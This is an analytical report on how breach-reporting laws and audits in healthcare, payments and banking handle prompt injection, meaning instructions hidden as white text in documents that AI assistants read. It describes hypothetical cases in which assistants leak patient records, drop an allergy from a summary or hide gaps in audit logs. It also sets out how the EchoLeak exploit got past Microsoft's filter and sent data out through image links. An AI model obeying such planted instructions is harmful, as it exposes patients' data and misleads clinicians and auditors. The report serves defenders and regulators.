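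If an ordinary mail filter had instead blocked the assistant's attempt to send the records, nobody outside would have acquired anything, and the group could probably demonstrate a low probability of compromise. Limiting who can receive records therefore spares a hospital some reporting duties as well as the loss itself.

The group must write to each of the 640 patients in plain language, explaining what happened and suggesting how they can protect themselves. It must notify HHS at the same time and, if more than 500 of the patients live in one state, prominent media there. Most states have their own breach laws, though one notice can often satisfy both HIPAA and state law.

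If the white text had asked for a single record and the hospital had discovered the breach in January 2027, it would have had until the end of February 2028, almost 14 months, to tell HHS. About 95% of the breach reports in 2022 (61,642 of 64,592) concerned fewer than ten people, according to HHS's *Supporting Statement for HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rules*. An attacker who tested a new wording on one patient at each of a hundred hospitals could finish long before HHS received the first report.

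A vendor can add further delay because it has up to 60 days after discovering the leak to tell the hospital. The hospital normally then has 60 days of its own to tell patients, who might wait 120 days in total. The wait is shorter if the vendor is legally the hospital's "agent", roughly a person or company acting on its behalf and under its control. The law then treats the hospital as knowing what the vendor knows, so both 60-day periods start together. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. Its log may record when it sent the files, but the leak counts as discovered only when a person reads the log or should have read it.

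The group must also file a Form 8-K if a reasonable investor would consider the leak important. A leak of 640 records probably isn't important enough at a company with 30 hospitals. If the same letter went to all 30, the resulting leaks might be, because the SEC's definition of an incident includes a series of related occurrences. The filing would describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact or likely impact on the company.

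Many companies prefer to disclose less serious incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading with no deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). Upbound Group did this in 2026 and promised to reassess if the facts changed, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data. The facts often do change, and River Financial Corp, which filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026, followed up with three amendments.

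The SEC may remove Item 1.05. Trade groups petitioned for this in 2025, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from manufacturers, a bank and consumer groups. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), signed by finance industry associations, repeated the request in April and argued that the older disclosure rules are adequate. Those rules would give the hospital group more discretion over when to tell investors about a leak.

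### What missing logs do to the presumption

The hospital may not know exactly what its assistant did. In March, a receptionist might find the white text in a letter that the assistant processed in January. By then, the system might have deleted its record of what the model read and wrote.

If other evidence shows that a file went out, the missing logs leave the hospital in a worse position, because the rule puts the burden of proof on the hospital and requires it to notify everyone whose data it reasonably believes the outsider obtained. Suppose the records system shows that the assistant opened 4,000 patients' records that week, while the mail server shows only that one large attachment left. An investigator could use the prompts and tool calls to identify the 640 patients affected, but if those logs are missing, the hospital may have to write to all 4,000.

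If there is no evidence that any data left, however, the missing logs may help the hospital avoid reporting. The presumption treats an impermissible disclosure as a breach, but a mere suspicion of disclosure does not trigger it. A hospital that finds white text in a letter and has no record of the assistant's response can say that it knows only of an attempt. If data did leak, a hospital with better logs would have found the leak and reported it.

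HHS has two ways to resist this. The first is the diligence standard, because a hospital that discarded the only evidence, or never collected it, will struggle to show that reasonable effort would not have revealed the breach. The second is to extend its 2016 ransomware guidance, in which HHS held that criminals who encrypt patient data have "acquired" it by taking control of it, even if they never copied a file. Someone whose instructions an assistant is following arguably controls any records the assistant can open. If HHS accepted that reasoning, finding a successful hidden instruction would be enough to trigger the presumption of a breach, and the hospital would need logs to rebut it. That would be a considerable extension, though, because ransomware locks the hospital out of its own records, while the assistant leaves them in place.

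Hospitals also need to log more than most would expect. A list of sent documents misses data that leaves by another route, such as in the address of a web image. An investigator needs the text the model received from each document, its tool calls and every outside address it contacted. These logs contain patient data, just as the prompt logs recommended to merchants can contain card numbers, so they need protection too.

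### When a false summary harms a patient

The line might instead tell the assistant to leave out a penicillin allergy. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends a week in intensive care.

This outcome is the worst for the patient but one of the least likely to require a report. Nobody outside the hospital received any data, and using a record for treatment is permitted, so there is almost certainly no HIPAA breach. The event qualifies more easily as a security incident, because that definition includes "interference with system operations" and a stranger has changed how the hospital's system works. This partly avoids the earlier question of whether a new but false summary damages the integrity of data. But a security incident leads only to an internal record, since the Security Rule, according to HHS, generally doesn't require a hospital to report incidents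 to outsiders.

The FDA's reporting rules cover this kind of harm only if the software is a device. A summary tool for doctors probably isn't one, but the CT tool that drafts a report from a scan and a letter is. If white text made it omit a tumour and the patient died because treatment came too late, the hospital would have ten working days to tell both the manufacturer and the FDA, and the manufacturer would have 30 days to report. To trigger these duties, the information need only reasonably suggest that the device may have caused or contributed to the death. The manufacturer would have to report even if the radiologist should have looked at the scan, because the FDA counts user error as one of the ways a device can contribute.

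Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise "perform as intended". The intended performance is what the manufacturer promises customers, in this case an accurate description of a liver. The tool failed to provide that, although the manufacturer might say that its model is supposed to follow instructions and did. A radiologist who caught the missing tumour in time would therefore still have uncovered a reportable malfunction. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that cause no injury, so the manufacturer would learn of this one only if the radiologist chose to complain.

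European device law is similar and also covers events that might have led to serious harm. The larger difference is that Europe treats more decision support software as a device, so a missing allergy is more likely to lead to a report there than in the United States.

State law is the remaining reporting route for the American hospital with an unregulated summary tool. Many states require hospitals to report to the state health department any medication error that causes death or serious injury. The report might well give the wrong cause. An investigator who compares the prescription with the patient's record would find the allergy correctly listed, conclude that the doctor had overlooked it, and have no reason to check the referral letter.

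### When the model ignores the line

If the assistant ignores the white text and writes a normal summary, the hidden instruction is still a security incident under HIPAA, because the definition includes attempts. The hospital must identify it, respond and document the outcome. HHS lets the hospital judge how much effort this requires. Its example is a "ping", a signal an outsider sends to check whether a computer is there. A hospital might decide that pings need little or no response and record them only as aggregate statistics, but that a suspicious pattern of pings needs more.

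The same approach suits hidden instructions. A group that processes 50,000 letters a month need not investigate each stray line, but if eleven letters from different practices contain the same sentence, someone is probably running a campaign. HHS suggests that organisations consider whether looking for such patterns is reasonable. Attempts are hard to notice because a model that doesn't follow a hidden instruction produces the same summary it would from a clean letter. The hospital learns of the attempt only if a filter flags it or the model's output mentions it.

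The vendor may be better placed to notice, and its contractual duty to report security incidents includes attempts. But many contracts have a standing clause that counts as advance notice of all failed attempts. That is sensible for pings, but with hidden instructions it means the hospital isn't told that someone has started trying, which is the information it most needs.

HHS estimates that organisations document about 92 million incidents a year that are not breaches. It reached this figure by assuming one incident a week at each of 1.77 million organisations, so the figure provides no information about attacks of any kind.

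An organisation does not have to report a hidden instruction to anyone outside if its system ignored it. The device performed as intended, no account data was at risk, and investors have no cause for concern. The banking agencies specifically considered near misses and decided that an incident counts only if it results in actual harm. Regulators therefore miss much of what they could learn about attackers' methods before those methods work, because the information stays inside the organisations that were lucky or well defended.

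### EchoLeak and flaws with no known victim

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and files. The attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient did not have to open it.

The email's instructions were worded as if for its human reader, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents. It followed the instructions and placed sensitive details from those documents in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image through a Microsoft service it trusted, which sent the details to the attacker.

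Aim Labs had told Microsoft about the flaw in January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, rated it critical, listed it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and said no customers had been affected.

If the hospital group had been using Copilot that spring, it would have had little to report, because a researcher's demonstration on a test account is neither an attempt against the hospital nor a disclosure of its data. Microsoft would have had to tell the hospital about any incident it knew of, but it knew of none. A sensible hospital would have updated its risk analysis and asked Microsoft what evidence supported the statement about customers. The hospital could have done little to check the answer, because a leak would have looked like a browser loading a picture.

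The answer changes if the researcher tests the flaw on the hospital's live system and sees real records. The presumption of a breach then applies, because an outsider, however well-meaning, has accessed the records. But the four factors would favour the hospital, since it knows who the researcher is, what they saw and that they have deleted it.

Device manufacturers have a more developed procedure. A manufacturer that corrects a flaw posing an unacceptable risk to patients must normally report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. Under 2016 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce this if nobody has been seriously hurt and the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats. A manufacturer could probably qualify for this when the flaw involves hidden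 instructions, because it can reduce the risk by cutting the tool's access to letters. The FDA might then never receive a report, but other manufacturers with the same weakness might still hear of the problem.

Listed companies have no comparable duty to announce a flaw under Item 1.05, because that item concerns incidents. A bank also does not have to tell its regulator within 36 hours about a flaw that nobody has exploited, because it has caused no actual harm.

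### The same attack at a bank

The 36-hour rule has two steps. The first requires a "computer-security incident", meaning an event that does actual harm to a system or its data by compromising confidentiality, integrity or availability. The bakery that hid its tax debt from a bank's loan assistant arguably caused one. NIST, whose terms the agencies broadly followed, describes a system as having integrity when it performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation, and the loan assistant did not.

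The case fails at the second step, which requires that the incident has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to. The agencies judge whether a loss is material by its effect on the whole organisation, and one bad loan is immaterial to a bank with $80 billion in assets. Even several hundred such loans might not qualify, because the rule concerns operations that stop working properly, and this bank would still be making loans, though to the wrong people. The agencies' examples are mostly outages, ransomware and failed upgrades, although one could argue that the quality of the bank's lending had been "degraded".

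The bank's response is more likely to trigger the rule than the attack itself is. If the bank found the weakness, switched the assistant off and could not process small-business loans for a week, that might be a material disruption. One of the agencies' examples is malware that forces a bank to disconnect compromised products supporting its core business from the internet. This creates an unfortunate incentive, because a bank that quietly left the assistant running could more easily argue that it had nothing to report.

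An earlier draft of the rule would have required banks to report more incidents, including those involving potential harm and violations of a bank's security or acceptable use policies. The agencies removed both categories after banks objected that they would produce a flood of trivial notices. The agencies' reasons were sound for most incidents. They encourage a bank in doubt to contact its regulator, and they generally don't expect to penalise a notice that turns out to be unnecessary.

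The assistant's supplier probably would not have to give notice either. It must do so only when a service is disrupted or degraded for at least four hours, and a hijacked assistant usually keeps running at normal speed.

The bank would still have to report the bakery to the government, but for suspected loan fraud. Banks must file a suspicious activity report when they detect a suspected federal crime, and lying to get a loan is one. The report would name the bakery and describe the fraud, and it might mention the white text as a minor detail. If the attack had instead exposed a depositor's personal data, separate guidance on customer information would call for the bank to tell its regulator as soon as possible.

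In the European Union, a supervisor would weigh how many clients the incident affected, how long it lasted, what data was lost and how much it cost. The bakery's single loan wouldn't count as a major incident there either.

### The pending rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to give the federal government a single picture of serious attacks across industries. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, although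 anyone may do so voluntarily.

The proposal would have applied to hospitals with at least 100 beds, and so to much of the hospital group. It would have covered substantial losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and serious effects on the safety of operations. The 640 records might have met that standard, but the ignored line and the researcher's flaw plainly would not have. The final version may be narrower, because many comments asked for a smaller scope and closer alignment with other reporting rules. The government hasn't published it, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how much CISA has changed the proposal.

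### What the forms can record

Even if a hospital promptly and honestly reports a breach caused by a hidden instruction, the report may not be included in any count of such breaches. HHS's *Breach Portal Required Information*, a copy of the questions on its breach form, lists five types of breach: hacking or IT incident, improper disposal, loss, theft, and unauthorised access or disclosure. The hospital also picks a location, such as email, a network server or an electronic medical record. Neither list has an entry for an AI system. A February 2024 copy of the form from Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) has the same layout.

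A hospital could reasonably report the leaked records either as hacking, because an outsider caused the leak, or as unauthorised disclosure, because the hospital's own program sent the files. The form has a free-text description of up to 4,000 characters, which is enough to explain that instructions hidden as white text in a letter caused the leak, if the hospital has worked that out. The checkboxes for what the hospital did afterwards include stronger passwords, encryption and staff training, but restricting an AI assistant's permissions would have to go under new technical safeguards or "other".

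The public list of large breaches gives less detail. It has separate columns for the type of breach and its location. The attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare, then listed as affecting 100 million people, appears as "Hacking/IT Incident" and "Network Server". A breach caused by a hidden instruction could be listed the same way, so anyone counting the hospitals that had suffered one would have to obtain and read the breach descriptions.

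CISA revised its own form on 9 November 2026 to collect better detail. According to Mascellino, reporters now indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A hidden instruction is hard to classify this way. It contains no malware, but it could count as social engineering if a machine can be deceived, as hacking in a loose sense, or as an insider threat if one accepts the PCI Council's comparison of an AI system to a malicious insider. The form also describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE lists indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, a separate catalogue for AI systems, so a reporter who knows only ATT&CK may not find the right term.

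In other reports, the writer decides how to describe the cause. Under the OCC's *Bulletin 2021-55* (2021), a bank can give its 36-hour notice by email or telephone. A company filing a Form 8-K writes in prose, and may omit technical details that would hamper its response. The European template for financial firms lists attack techniques, including social engineering and data theft, and ends with "other". Adding a box for hidden instructions to any of these forms would take little work. Only attacks that someone had recognised would be counted, but those are now scattered among the other categories.

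## What auditors and examiners test

An auditor can plant an instruction in a test document to see whether an AI system follows it, and so find the weakness before an attacker does. Few of the people who check hospitals, shops, banks and device makers have to run this test. They mostly read policies, settings and reports, and interview staff.

| Checker | What they examine | Hidden-instruction test |
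|---|---|---|
| PCI assessor | Documents, settings, interviews and test reports, following written procedures | Arguably required, as part of the yearly penetration test |
| SOC 2 auditor | Controls that the company itself describes | Optional |
| HITRUST assessor | Policies, procedures and samples showing that staff follow them | Optional; the AI certificate requires security tests but doesn't specify this one |
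| EU notified body | The manufacturer's technical file and quality system | Not named, but the body can demand further tests |
| HIPAA investigator | Risk analysis and other records, usually after a complaint or breach | Absent |
| Bank examiner | Governance, controls and suppliers | Absent, though an examiner may ask about one |
| Bank's internal audit | Whatever the bank's audit plan covers | Optional |

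### Card payment assessors and penetration testers

For each PCI DSS requirement, the assessor follows testing procedures that specify which documents to examine, whom to interview and what to observe. Under Requirement 11.4, a penetration tester, rather than the assessor, attacks the software. *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements (v4.0)* (2026), by the vendor Affordable Pentesting, points out that PCI DSS, unlike SOC 2 and HIPAA, explicitly requires penetration tests.

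According to Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing*, a page from another vendor, merchants must arrange a test at least every 12 months, after any significant change, and again after fixing what the tester found. The tester doesn't have to be a PCI assessor.

The security firm Blaze Infosec notes that the test must cover at least the kinds of vulnerability listed in Requirement 6.2.4. That list includes injection-type flaws, and vulnerability to hidden instructions probably counts as one. If it does, the boot shop's yearly test should include emails with planted instructions, and an assessor could reject a report that covered only SQL injection. Of the checks described here, this one comes closest to a mandatory test for hidden instructions, but a tester who has used the same scripts for years may not interpret "injection-type" to include them.

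The repeat test works only if a fix removes the flaw, so at the boot shop the tester should check the refund service's own safeguard rather than the model.

A new model could count as a significant change, since the standard's examples include major software upgrades. The shop can act on this only if its vendor announces the change.

Enforcement is also weak. The merchant's bank usually monitors compliance, and *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) argues that the bank may hesitate to punish a customer it could lose. The paper cites Verizon figures in which only 32.4% of organisations complied fully in 2022. A merchant that struggles to meet the explicit requirements is unlikely to take on one that depends on interpretation, especially if it assesses itself with a form such as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants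 and Attestation of Compliance* (2024).

### SOC 2 and the company's own description

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, written mainly for the company's customers. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant judges them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

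The vendor of the clinic's assistant might describe a filter that scans incoming letters for hidden instructions. For a Type 2 report, the auditor could pick 25 days at random and confirm from the logs that the filter ran on each day. The report would accurately record no exceptions, even if the filter missed every instruction in white text. If the vendor described no such control, the auditor might have nothing to test, although the risk assessment criteria would be a reason to ask about hidden instructions.

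The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes guidelines that tell auditors of AI applications to check whether a SOC 2 report covered AI-specific risks, and to look for records of penetration tests or red teaming (simulated attacks by specialists). Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* adds checks on adversarial threats and on whether red teaming is a formal practice. These guidelines are voluntary, but a clinic could ask its vendor the same questions, which a SOC 2 logo on the vendor's website doesn't answer.

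### HITRUST's AI certificate

HITRUST, a private organisation whose security certificates are common in American health care, offers an optional AI security certificate on top of its ordinary ones, with up to 44 extra requirements. Prompt injection is among the 13 threats HITRUST considers. One requirement lists prompt injection as an example of the threats a company must identify before using a new model, at least every six months afterwards, and after any incident. Other requirements cover input filters, logs and limits on what the model can access.

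The requirement on testing is less specific. A company must commission security tests, such as red teaming, before it uses a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. HITRUST suggests that assessors sample test reports and confirm that the tests happened on time and that the company acted on the results. But its examples of threats to test for are poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. An assessor who followed only these examples, without comparing the two requirements, could accept a report that doesn't cover planted instructions.

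HITRUST (2024) awards the certificate based on the average score across the AI requirements, which must be at least 83 or 62, depending on the type of assessment. If all 44 requirements applied, a company that scored zero on seven and full marks on the rest would average 84. On that criterion alone, it could meet the higher minimum without testing for any AI threat.

The certificate is also only for companies that provide AI systems, so the clinic's vendor could apply but the clinic could not. In one of HITRUST's examples, staff at a job board upload applicants' CVs by hand to another company's chatbot, which decides who should proceed. The job board can't get the certificate because it hasn't built AI into its own system, even though a CV is an obvious place to hide an instruction. HITRUST planned to add requirements for such users in version 12 of its framework, due in late 2025, but was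 still issuing updates to version 11 in May 2026.

That May update made OWASP's list of risks for language model applications available as an optional part of an assessment (HITRUST, 2026). OWASP ranks prompt injection first, so a clinic could ask its vendor to select this option. HITRUST says a separate set of changes, planned for later in 2026, concerns attackers who use AI to find software flaws faster. Those changes would do little to stop a model from following instructions hidden in a letter.

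HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments are breach-free. The figure covers its certificates in general and can't account for leaks that nobody noticed, which are a particular problem with hidden instructions.

### Notified bodies and HIPAA investigators

A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU government authorises to assess products before sale. For the CT tool that drafts radiology reports, it would review the manufacturer's technical file, including any security tests, and audit its quality system. The Medical Device Regulation does not mention hidden instructions, but it lets the body request further tests or carry them out itself. A reviewer who knew about the attack could therefore ask for tests using scans and letters with planted instructions. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a notified body that isn't satisfied with the manufacturer's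 tests to run its own where appropriate. These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

A HIPAA investigation usually follows a complaint or breach. The investigator would probably focus on the clinic's documents, as in the Office for Civil Rights' risk analysis initiative, and would have no standard procedure for testing the assistant with attacks.

The Security Rule requires the clinic to carry out periodic technical and non-technical evaluations, including after changes in operations or technology that affect the security of ePHI. Giving an AI assistant access to every record is such a change. But the rule doesn't specify any test, so the clinic could meet the technical part with a vulnerability scan that doesn't check how the assistant handles a letter.

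Park and Hastings estimate HIPAA's success rate at about 92%, but this figure does not measure how many organisations comply. They start with the penalty rate in 2022, which was about 22 penalties among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, or roughly one in 125,000. They multiply that rate by 10,000 and subtract the result from one, so the figure depends on how rarely the office penalises anyone and on the choice of multiplier.

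### What bank examiners ask

Reuters has described bank examinations twice in 2026, both times from unnamed sources. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, says that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. One source said that the subject came up in every one. Examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about:

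- limits on what data a tool can reach or infer, and on how it behaves;
- human oversight, including "kill switches" and who has the authority to use them;
- suppliers and their subcontractors, and how the bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

The sources said that examiners were gathering information and not yet prescribing what banks should do. The examiners' central concern was that AI systems might exceed what they are supposed to do or access. Asking banks about this helps with hidden instructions, because a bank has to list its assistant's permissions to answer properly. A kill switch is less useful because someone must first notice that the assistant is following an outsider's instructions.

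Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters that by October three top American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

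The question about cyber defence matters because a defensive agent works largely with material that comes from attackers, such as suspicious emails and logs of attempted attacks. The agent may also have permission to block accounts or change security settings.

Neither report mentions an examiner asking who can write the text that an AI system reads, or asking to see a test with planted instructions. This is only weak evidence that examiners don't ask, because a few sources were summarising private conversations for journalists. Examiners could naturally do both under the testing component of the OCC's November framework for super intelligence.

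A bank's internal auditors are in a better position to run such a test. They work for the bank but are independent of the department that uses the assistant, and they can return whenever the system changes. They could send the loan assistant a bakery's accounts with instructions hidden in white text and watch what it does. Nothing requires this test, so it will happen only if the audit team thinks of it.

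### What internal audit found in one system

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, by Krishna Mohan Guda and colleagues, describes what such checks found in a working system. The system verifies applicants' identities, a process known as "know your customer", for an American consumer credit product. Previously, staff and conventional software handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. With AI agents, about four in five cases finish on the same day. The rest go to human reviewers, who finish within a week.

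One agent coordinates four others. They verify identity documents, fetch data from a credit bureau, check which policy on bank transfers applies, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and gives reasons. Five control rules govern the process:

1. Every tool call, policy lookup and decision carries the same case number.
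2. Each agent can use only the tools that its task requires.
3. Agents apply only the policy that is currently approved and in effect.
4. The model receives selected fields with personal data removed or replaced, never a whole document.
5. An auditor can reconstruct the basis for a decision from the case number alone.

The fourth rule protects most against hidden instructions. White text in the margin of a payslip would normally never reach the model, because other software extracts only the fields the check needs. But an applicant could put an instruction inside one of those fields, such as the employer's name, and Guda and colleagues accept that it might reach the model. Prompt injection is the only one of their six threats they don't claim to prevent.

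One suggested way to detect a hidden instruction afterwards is to compare the recorded reasons for a decision with those the lender's policy would produce. The two would differ if the instruction made an agent pass an applicant whom the policy would refer for review. The comparison would miss an instruction that made the agent accept a forged document as genuine, because the decision would still follow the policy.

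The paper also proves that an automated check on the records approves a case if and only if the case satisfied all five rules. The proof assumes that every tool call and model request passes through the control points, that the log records everything relevant, and that nobody can alter it. Even then, a fully documented decision can be wrong. A confused deputy, for example, uses a permitted tool for an improper purpose without breaking any of the rules.

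The paper reports three failures, none involving an attacker. In the first, the lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept requiring the check because the new policy was still waiting for a required human sign-off. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's monitoring had missed. In the second, the logs of tool calls had no case numbers, so nobody could reliably connect them to decisions, and developers had to change and retest every tool. In the third, about one in nine applicants couldn't use the system because it required two working contact channels and they had only one.

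Guda and colleagues emphasise that internal audit or observation in production, not adversarial testing, revealed important failures. This is a good reason to give internal auditors access to the logs, but it is poor evidence about the value of adversarial tests because the paper reports no results from any. An agent could have followed a planted instruction without causing any of the three problems that people noticed.

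Access reviews also found that the agents initially ran under accounts with far more permissions than any single task needed, and that no job role justified those permissions. This finding matters more for hidden instructions because, although nobody had abused the permissions, they would have determined how much damage a successful attack could do. An auditor can find this kind of problem without knowing about prompt injection.

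This account covers one deployment and comes from the people who built it, and the institution's audit records are confidential. It inconsistently describes the human sign-off as both the cause of the first failure and part of the remedy. The published code runs on synthetic data, so others can use it to check the rules but not what happened in production.

### Evidence that a control works

The 25 days of filter logs in the SOC 2 example are evidence that a control exists and that staff keep it switched on, but not that it stops an attacker. Microsoft's prompt injection filter was in place when Aim Labs bypassed it with EchoLeak, so an auditor who checked only that it was running would have found nothing wrong.

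Evidence that a control works has to come from someone trying to defeat it. A useful test record for the clinic's assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Content sources | Referral letters, portal messages and scanned faxes; calendar invitations not tested |
| Attempts | 60 instructions, each tried 20 times in each source, with rewording after failures: 3,600 attempts |
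| Permissions at stake | Open any record, send documents to approved practices, change appointments |
| Results | The assistant obeyed 18 times: 11 attempts to send a record, all blocked by the recipient list, and 7 false summaries, none blocked |
| Version tested | Date, model, standing instructions, filters and tools |
| Next test | Before any change to the model, tools or sources, and within a year |

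The entry for the untested source is one of the most valuable because it shows where the clinic has no evidence. A good result on letters may not hold for calendar invitations, which the software might process differently. As with the bank's validation arithmetic, even a test in which every attack fails supports conclusions only about similar attacks.

The assistant obeyed the hidden instructions in 0.5% of attempts. The recipient list blocked every leak, which is fairly good evidence that the clinic has a working control against leaks. The clinic has no working control against false summaries, although there were fewer of them. A report that gave only the overall rate, or left out the assistant's permissions, would hide this difference.

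The model version matters because a vendor can replace the model overnight. A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers a past period, so by the time the clinic reads it, the vendor may have moved to a model the auditor never saw. HITRUST handles this better by requiring security tests before a new model goes into use. The clinic could write the same requirement into its contract and add a right to see the results.

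### When the auditor's own AI reads the evidence

Auditors have begun to use AI to read the evidence they collect, and that evidence comes from the organization being audited. Suppose the boot shop's activity logs have a three-week gap. An employee adds a line in white text to the shop's logging policy, telling any system that reads it to describe the logs as complete. If the assessor's AI tool follows that instruction, its summary may omit the gap.

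An honest client could also supply a manipulated document. The PCI Council advises merchants to keep their agents' prompts in their logs, so a customer's hidden instruction may still be in the log when the assessor's tool reads it. An attacker could write the instruction to make such a tool skip the entry containing it.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (March 2025) allows AI to review documents, source code and logs, prepare working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for the final report. Under the guidance, AI should not decide whether a merchant complies, interpret complex requirements, carry out inspections or authorise the release of findings. In its announcement, the Council stressed that human assessors remain responsible for all findings.

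The guidance also tells assessors to get the client's consent, test their tools against known benchmarks, and have someone who didn't develop the tool validate its accuracy. If the merchant uses its own AI to monitor compliance, the assessor can't rely on that tool's conclusions and has to take independent samples.

The guidance discusses the risks of honest mistakes, bias and breaches of confidentiality. It warns that AI may misunderstand a finding or overlook an important factor, but it doesn't consider that someone may have written the evidence to cause such errors. This omission is surprising because the party supplying evidence for an audit may have a strong reason to mislead. The Council published its principles for merchants, which do mention prompt injection, six months later.

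Some of the safeguards would still help. Assessors have to compare AI-generated content with the raw data and check that summaries are complete, which would reveal the three weeks missing from the summary of the shop's logs. But the guidance recommends AI partly because it can search thousands of logs that would take a person days, and an assessor who wants to save that time will probably check only a sample. The guidance also bars AI from making final decisions, but an assessor can't weigh a problem that the tool left out.

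Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* that planted instructions can make language models falsify industrial compliance documents, though some models resist them much better than others.

An assessment firm could reduce the risk without waiting for new guidance. Its tool could compare the text it extracts from each file with the text visible on the page, which would expose most white text. The firm could keep each client's evidence separate, so that an instruction in one client's file can't reach another's. The guidance already tells firms to use AI only on types of evidence for which they have tested it, and those tests could include planted instructions.

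## What regulators have said is missing

Auditors rarely test for hidden instructions, partly because hardly any rule requires them to. Several of the bodies responsible for the rules have said publicly that their work on AI is unfinished, but their admissions differ. An agency may exclude a technology from its guidance, ask the public for information, publish non-binding advice that names the attack, or admit that no complete fix exists.

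An exclusion removes one set of expectations but leaves a firm's other duties in place. A request for information creates no duty, but once an agency has publicly described an attack, a firm can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. Advice that names the attack has the same effect, and also suggests which precautions an investigator might consider reasonable. An admission that no complete fix exists makes it harder for regulators to require one or for vendors to claim they sell one.

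When a regulator doesn't mention a threat, it isn't admitting that its rules have a gap. HHS left prompt injection out of its discussion of new technologies, perhaps because it thought the general duties covered it or because nobody raised it. Listing a threat isn't an admission that the rules can't handle it, either. The FDA's draft lists model evasion because the agency expects manufacturers to deal with it.

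| Regime | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | HHS asked in its 2025 proposal whether any technology could cause harm that the Security Rule can't mitigate | Request for information |
| PCI DSS | The Council's 2025 principles recommend protecting AI systems against prompt injection | Non-binding advice |
| Bank models | SR 26-2 puts generative and agentic AI out of scope | Exclusion |
| Medical devices | The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper seeks views on tests that include prompt injection | Request for information |

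The clearest admissions come from outside these regimes. One is David C's article for the NCSC, and another is a NIST report from 2024.

### The banking agencies' promised request

In April 2026, when the three banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the OCC announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems.

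In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described the request as a plan. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so banks have had no questions to study or answer.

The announcement doesn't mention security. The agencies could easily request comment on accuracy, explainability and validation without asking who can write the text a bank's assistant reads. A bank could still raise hidden instructions in its response, as a clinic could have done when HHS asked about new technologies.

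According to Goodwin, the OCC wrote in its spring 2026 report that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. It also listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving". The OCC thus acknowledges that methods for validating these systems are unsettled, but the remark concerns validation in general, so it would be a stretch to cite it as an admission about hidden instructions.

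The OCC's November framework for super intelligence partly fills the gap for its own examiners, but some state officials want more. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The attorneys general's warning doesn't change banks' current obligations.

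The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also looked at AI in finance. It said in 2025 that regulators had told it they were assessing the risks, according to The Financial Express. That statement doesn't identify a gap in the rules.

### What NIST asked about agents

Rules for hospitals, shops and banks often use terms from NIST, although NIST doesn't regulate those sectors. HHS adapted its definition of vulnerability from NIST, and the PCI Council has mapped its standard to NIST's cybersecurity framework. A NIST document that covers hidden instructions could therefore influence several regimes.

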